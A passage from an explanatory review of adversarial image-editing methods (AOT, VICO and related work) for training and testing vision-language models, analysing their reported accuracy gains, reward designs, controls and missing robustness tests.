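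The researchers predicted the robot's success rate from these edited pictures without running the robot on them. They measured how far each picture was from the training pictures in the policy's internal representation, and flagged those beyond a certain distance as anomalies. They set that distance so that 65% of pictures in normal conditions were unflagged, matching the robot's success rate in those conditions. If 80% of the pictures with a raised table were anomalies, for example, the predicted success rate there would be 20%.

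The predictions ranked the twelve changes fairly well. The rank correlations between predicted and real success rates were 0.8 and 0.7 for the two policies, where 1 would be a perfect match. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The method correctly predicted that changing the table's height would reduce success far more than having a person stand close by. In the trials, the new height cut one policy's success rate to about 10%, while the person made almost no difference.

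Majumdar and colleagues describe both errors, 10 and 19 points, as roughly within the noise of about 20 trials per condition. Chance alone would produce an average error of up to about 9 points, so noise could plausibly explain the 10-point error but not all of the 19-point one. When they used real pictures from the robot instead of edited ones, the errors were 20 and 21 points. Predictions from the edited pictures were therefore no worse, although there were five times as many of these pictures, which reduces noise. Much of the remaining error may come from treating an unusual picture as a sign of failure.

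The experiment supports using edited pictures to rank broad changes in a scene, but it concerns robot control, not VQA. People chose the twelve changes, and each prediction is an average over 100 pictures. An adversary instead selects the individual pictures that most hurt the model's performance, and these are more likely to depend on editing artifacts that no real scene would reproduce. Majumdar and colleagues noticed such artifacts in their own pictures, where the editor changed the lighting but left the shadows as they were.

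Researchers could run the equivalent trial for VQA with only a camera. For each successful edit that added an object, they would place a similar object in a real scene and photograph the scene with and without it. The share of these edits for which the real object also changes the target's answer would measure how well failures on edited pictures carry over to real scenes.

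## Training on the adversary's edits

If a target model fails because its training data lacked certain kinds of images, training it on such images should help. Training on an adversary's edits may therefore repair the model, and it also tests whether missing data caused the failures. To interpret the result, researchers need to train another copy of the model on unedited images, since extra training may help by itself. They also need to train a new adversary against the repaired model, which may have learned to handle only the old edits.

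Mouselinos and colleagues tried such a repair in 2022 on RN, one of the targets in their CLEVR game, by adding the adversary's scenes to its training data. RN became only marginally more robust and did slightly worse on ordinary CLEVR questions. The researchers give no figures for either change and don't say whether they retrained the adversary afterwards.

That omission makes the result hard to explain. If they tested RN with the old adversary, RN barely learned to resist an attack it had trained on. If they trained a new adversary, RN may have learned the old scenes well while the new adversary found different ones. The second explanation is plausible because, in their experiment with every placement of a few objects, the models needed many placements before the last errors disappeared.

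### The AOT defender

Bao and colleagues report much larger gains from AOT, which targets Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In each of its three rounds, the editor trains, then produces a set of edited pictures, and the VLM trains on a selection of them. The editor targets the improved VLM in the next round.

To select the pictures, the researchers have the VLM answer each question ten times with random sampling and keep a picture if three to seven answers are right. This removes pictures the VLM already handles and pictures that are too hard for it to learn from. Ten answers are a small sample, so the filter is rough. A picture the VLM gets right 80% of the time still has about a one-in-three chance of passing.

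The editor gets the highest reward when the VLM's most probable answer is wrong, but the researchers' filter discards pictures that the VLM almost always gets wrong. As the editor improves, more of its best attacks may therefore be useless for training.

Bao and colleagues train the VLM with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that replaces groups in which every answer earned the same reward. DAPO also raises the usual limit on probability increases from 1.2 to 1.28 times the old probability, which gives rare answers more room to become common. They give a reward of 1 for a right answer in the requested format, 0.8 for a right answer in another format and 0 for a wrong answer.

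The VLM's accuracy on the VStar test rose from 71.01% to 75.63% after one round, 77.31% after two, and 80.25% after three. Its accuracy on HRBench-4K rose from 64.12% to 72.38% over the three rounds.

### What unedited pictures achieve alone

Bao and colleagues also trained a copy of the VLM on pictures without the adversary's edits. It scored 74.79% on VStar and 71.75% on HRBench-4K, so training without the adversary produces almost all of the gain on HRBench-4K.

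The differences are easier to judge as numbers of questions. VStar's four sub-scores fit a test of 238 questions, in groups of 17, 30, 115 and 76. The original VLM answered 169 correctly, the copy trained on clean pictures 178, and the AOT version 191. The adversary therefore accounts for 13 of the 22 additional correct answers. The HRBench-4K scores fit 800 questions, with 513, 574 and 579 correct answers respectively, so the adversary accounts for 5 of the 66 additional correct answers there.

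Whether a lead of 13 questions could be chance depends on how many questions only one of the two trained versions answered correctly. If the AOT version alone got 20 right and the other version alone got seven, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but it could easily explain a split of 40 to 27. The paper doesn't give these counts, and it reports a single training run for each method.

Some of the VLM's gain from training on clean pictures may come from writing answers in a form the scoring program can read, not from better vision. The training questions are about where objects are, but the nine-question gain on VStar came entirely from questions about objects' attributes. The original VLM scored 18.56% on the validation questions of MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, while *VICO* lists 54.7% for the same model on MMMU. On the IQ-test questions in BLINK, a multiple-choice test of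 visual perception, the original VLM scored 0.67%, far below chance, probably because the program couldn't read many of its answers. AOT raised the IQ-test score to 10%, which may reflect readable answers as much as better reasoning.

The comparison with clean pictures also doesn't isolate the effect of the edits, because the adversary's pictures have passed the three-to-seven filter and Bao and colleagues don't describe a similar filter for the clean ones. Some of the 13 questions may therefore come from choosing pictures of suitable difficulty. Training on randomly edited pictures that pass the same filter would separate the two effects.

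The difficulty of the edits seems to matter. With the filter, the VLM scored 77.31% on VStar and 72.00% on HRBench-4K, the same as its second-round scores in the main results. With all the edits, it scored 76.47% and 70.75%. With only the hardest edits, it scored 73.11% and 69.88%, both lower than after training on clean pictures. On HRBench-4K, training on the adversary's edits beat training on clean pictures only with the filter, and the margin was two questions.

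Invalid edits may explain part of the harm from the hardest examples. If an edit changes the right answer but the label stays the same, a VLM that reads the picture correctly is marked wrong on every attempt, so the example looks extremely hard. Training on it then rewards the VLM for misreading the picture.

### The same pictures with other models

Bao and colleagues used the images made for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to train four other VLMs. The table shows percentage accuracy before training, after training on clean images, and after training on AOT's third-round images.

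| Model | VStar, before | VStar, clean | VStar, AOT | HRBench-4K, before | HRBench-4K, clean | HRBench-4K, AOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.01 | 74.79 | 80.25 | 64.12 | 71.75 | 72.38 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73.11 | 77.31 | 81.51 | 70.62 | 74.75 | 77.12 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.99 | 81.93 | 86.55 | 70.25 | 75.88 | 77.50 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 37.82 | 38.24 | 42.44 | 46.62 | 46.75 | 50.75 |
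| Gemma-3-27B | 51.26 | 53.78 | 55.88 | 57.88 | 60.12 | 63.25 |

Training on AOT's pictures gave higher scores than training on clean ones for all five models on both tests. This is better evidence for the adversary than the Qwen2.5-VL-7B result alone, although the ten comparisons are not independent because they share test questions and training pictures. With AOT's pictures, the four new models answered 5 to 11 more questions correctly on VStar and 13 to 32 more on HRBench-4K than with clean ones. The HRBench-4K gain was larger for all four than for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model the editor learned to attack, so the pictures' usefulness doesn't depend on weaknesses peculiar to that model.

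Training on unedited pictures hardly helped Gemma-3-4B, whose score rose by one question on each test. Nearly all of its improvement came from training on the edited pictures. The large effect of unedited pictures in the main experiment therefore does not hold for every model.

### An editor that aims for half-right answers

AOT rewards its editor for causing errors and then discards the edits that cause too many. *VICO* instead rewards its editor for making edits of the preferred difficulty. VICO's editor is a VLM from the same family as the model being trained. It writes editing commands that other programs carry out.

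What it may change depends on how the right answer can be checked:

- In CLEVR scenes, it may change, move, add or remove objects. A program then recomputes the answer from the new scene graph.
- In charts, it may change the table of numbers behind the picture if the answer appears in exactly one cell. A program looks up the new answer by the names of the row and column. If the answer appears in several cells or in none, the editor may change only the chart's style.
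- In photographs, it may change only areas outside the objects that the question depends on, and the recorded answer stays the same.

The model in training then answers each new question eight times. If p̂ is the share of right answers, the editor's reward is

exp(−4 × (p̂ − 0.5)²)

This value is 1 when half the answers are right and falls to about 0.37 when all of them are right or all are wrong. The researchers discard every edit for which the share of right answers is outside the range from 0.35 to 0.65, which with eight attempts leaves edits with three, four or five right answers. They train the editor to imitate the remaining edits, using five copies of those with four right answers and four copies of the others. This is closer to expert iteration than to GRPO, because the editor learns only from its successful edits. An earlier version trained the editor with GRPO but did not reliably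 produce edits of medium difficulty.

### Why half-right questions teach the most

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected reward is p, so in the basic update from the background section, a right answer has an advantage of 1 − p and a wrong answer has an advantage of −p.

Let g₁ be the average of ∇ log π over right answers and g₀ the average over wrong ones. Right answers occur with probability p and wrong ones with probability 1 − p, so the average update is

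p × (1 − p) × g₁ + (1 − p) × (−p) × g₀ = p(1 − p)(g₁ − g₀)

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and to zero at p = 0 or 1, where every answer earns the same reward. The training signal follows the same pattern if g₁ − g₀ doesn't change much with p. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which flattens the peak somewhat. With groups of eight, a question at p = 0.9 gives about 45% as strong a signal as one at p = 0.5, compared with 36% from p(1 − p) alone.

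A purely adversarial editor would receive a reward of 1 − p, the probability of a wrong answer. The table compares this reward with VICO's and with the strength of the learning signal.

| Chance of a right answer, p | Adversarial reward, 1 − p | VICO's reward | Learning signal, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
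| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |

The adversarial reward is highest for edits that reliably fool the model. Testers want such edits, but the model learns nothing from them, so the reward is a poor guide to useful training data. The reward is also highest when an edit makes the recorded answer wrong.

VICO's reward has a different flaw. An edit that hides the evidence for a yes-or-no question can earn the full reward, because a model that guesses is right half the time. The model would then train on the results of random guesses, so an editor that aims for medium difficulty still needs a strict validity check.

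The two rewards also encourage different edits when a picture is already hard. On photographs, the model in training initially got only about 21% of its answers right, and the editor's first round raised this to 65%. In one street scene, the editor removed a crowd and some traffic signs but kept the lamp and the sculpture that the question was about. An editor rewarded with 1 − p would have had no reason to make the picture easier in this way. VICO's results on photographs thus come largely from making pictures easier, so they are weak evidence on whether training on an adversary's attacks works.

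### Scores and controls

The main experiments train Qwen3-VL-8B on one kind of picture at a time. The table gives its average accuracy in per cent over nine tests. In that average, the mathematics and chart tests together carry the same weight as the general vision tests.

| Training pictures | Before training | GRPO without the editor | VICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR scenes | 63.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 |
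| Charts | 63.2 | 66.0 | 68.6 |
| Photographs | 63.2 | 62.3 | 67.9 |

Training without the editor produces roughly half of the improvement on CLEVR scenes and charts. On photographs, it slightly lowers the average, so the whole gain there comes from the editor.

Training with the editor raised the chart-trained model's score on the chart test ChartQA from 76.9% to 89.1%, while training without it reached 83.8%. Training on the best fixed set of edited charts, made with Google's image generator Nano Banana, reached only 81.9%. Adapting the edits to the model's current ability therefore seems to matter more than just having edited pictures. The editor first learned from editing examples written by GPT-5. Without that stage, training with the editor reached only 78.6%, because many of its commands did not work.

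The repair also did some damage. Of ChartQA's 2,500 test questions, 365 went from wrong to right and 64 went from right to wrong.

Another control measured how much faulty edits reduce the gain from training. The researchers spoiled 20% of the first round's training data, using blank pictures in half of these examples and pairing the other half with answers that belonged to different versions of the picture. Average accuracy rose from 63.6% to 66.0% in that round, compared with 66.8% when the data was not spoiled. The difference, which they describe as slight, is a quarter of the gain made with unspoiled data. These faults were also random, whereas an adversary rewarded for faulty edits would learn to produce more of them.

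### Why the gains shrink

The researchers expected VICO to improve the model less with each round. As the model gets better at unedited pictures, the editor has to make larger changes to bring its success rate back to one half, and the pictures become less like those in the test. They describe the expected gain from a round as

C × p(1 − p) − D × (p − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the success rate on the unedited picture, C is how much the model can still learn, and D is the cost of moving away from natural pictures. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best success rate to aim for:

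p* = 0.5 + [D / (C + D)] × (p₀ − 0.5)

With p₀ = 0.85, the best target is 0.57 if C is four times D. It rises to 0.78 if the model has little left to learn and D is four times C. In the second case, an editor that still aims for 0.5 would make changes whose drawbacks outweigh what the model learns from them.

The round-by-round results for charts match only part of this account. The middle columns give the percentage of correct answers on the training charts, and the last column gives the percentage of edits within VICO's preferred range.

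| Round | ChartQA accuracy | Right answers, unedited charts | Right answers, edited charts | Edits of medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.2 | 84.6 | 62.2 | 53.4 |
| 2 | 87.5 | 82.9 | 50.2 | 29.5 |
| 3 | 88.5 | 82.2 | 50.2 | 21.2 |
| 4 | 89.1 | 84.8 | 38.7 | 20.5 |
| 5 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 37.5 | 11.1 |

The gains do shrink. But according to the formula, the best target should rise from 50% towards the success rate on unedited charts, which was 88.9% by the fifth round. The success rate on edited charts instead fell to 37.5%, yet the researchers cite this fall as support for their account.

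A simpler explanation is that the editor increasingly missed its target of medium difficulty. In rounds 2 and 3, fewer than a third of the edits were of medium difficulty. Most were too easy or too hard, and these balanced out to an average success rate of almost exactly one half. The model therefore had fewer useful examples to learn from in each round, as well as fewer remaining errors to correct.

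The drop in round 5 is weak evidence that more editing does harm, because it amounts to about five questions out of 2,500. When the researchers repeated a first round of training on CLEVR scenes with three random starting points, ChartQA scores varied by 0.7 points, about four times the drop.

### Accuracy, robustness and a new adversary

The improvements reported for AOT and VICO are in accuracy on ordinary test pictures, not in robustness, which is the share of a model's correct answers that stay correct after an adversary's valid edits. Suppose a model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly and an adversary can overturn 40% of those answers, leaving 42. After further training, the model answers 80 correctly, and an adversary can again overturn 40%, leaving 48. The model now gives more correct answers both with and without the edits, but its robustness is still 60%.

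The decisive test is to train a new adversary against the repaired model. It should start from the same initial weights as the first adversary and have the same number of queries, kinds of edit and validity check. The researchers would then test both adversaries on new pictures that the original and repaired models both answer correctly.

If the first adversary fooled the original model on 50% of these pictures and now fools the repaired one on 15%, the model has learned to resist that adversary. If the new adversary fools the repaired model on 48%, the training protected it only against particular edits and left the underlying weakness in place. If the new adversary fools it on only 20%, the weakness has shrunk, at least for that kind of edit. Running the same test on a copy trained on clean pictures would show whether the adversary's edits were needed.

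In the robot games described in the background section, the retrained runner resisted the old adversary but lost to a new one, which shows why a new adversary is necessary.

None of the three studies reports this test. Mouselinos and colleagues mention a gain in robustness but not which adversary they used to measure it. Bao and colleagues come close, since the editor in each later round trains against a VLM that has learned from earlier attacks. But that editor continues from its previous weights, and the paper gives no fooling rate for any round. Bao and colleagues must have had the target's answers to compute the editor's rewards, so they could probably calculate these rates without new training.

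*VICO* reports success rates on freshly edited pictures, and for charts they don't show the model becoming more robust. In the first round, editing lowered accuracy on the training charts from 84.6% to 62.2%. In the fifth, it lowered accuracy from 88.9% to 37.5%, although the model had become much better at unedited charts. This is not a fair measure of robustness, because the editor had also trained for longer, and a chart crowded with nearly equal values can be hard for a person to read too.
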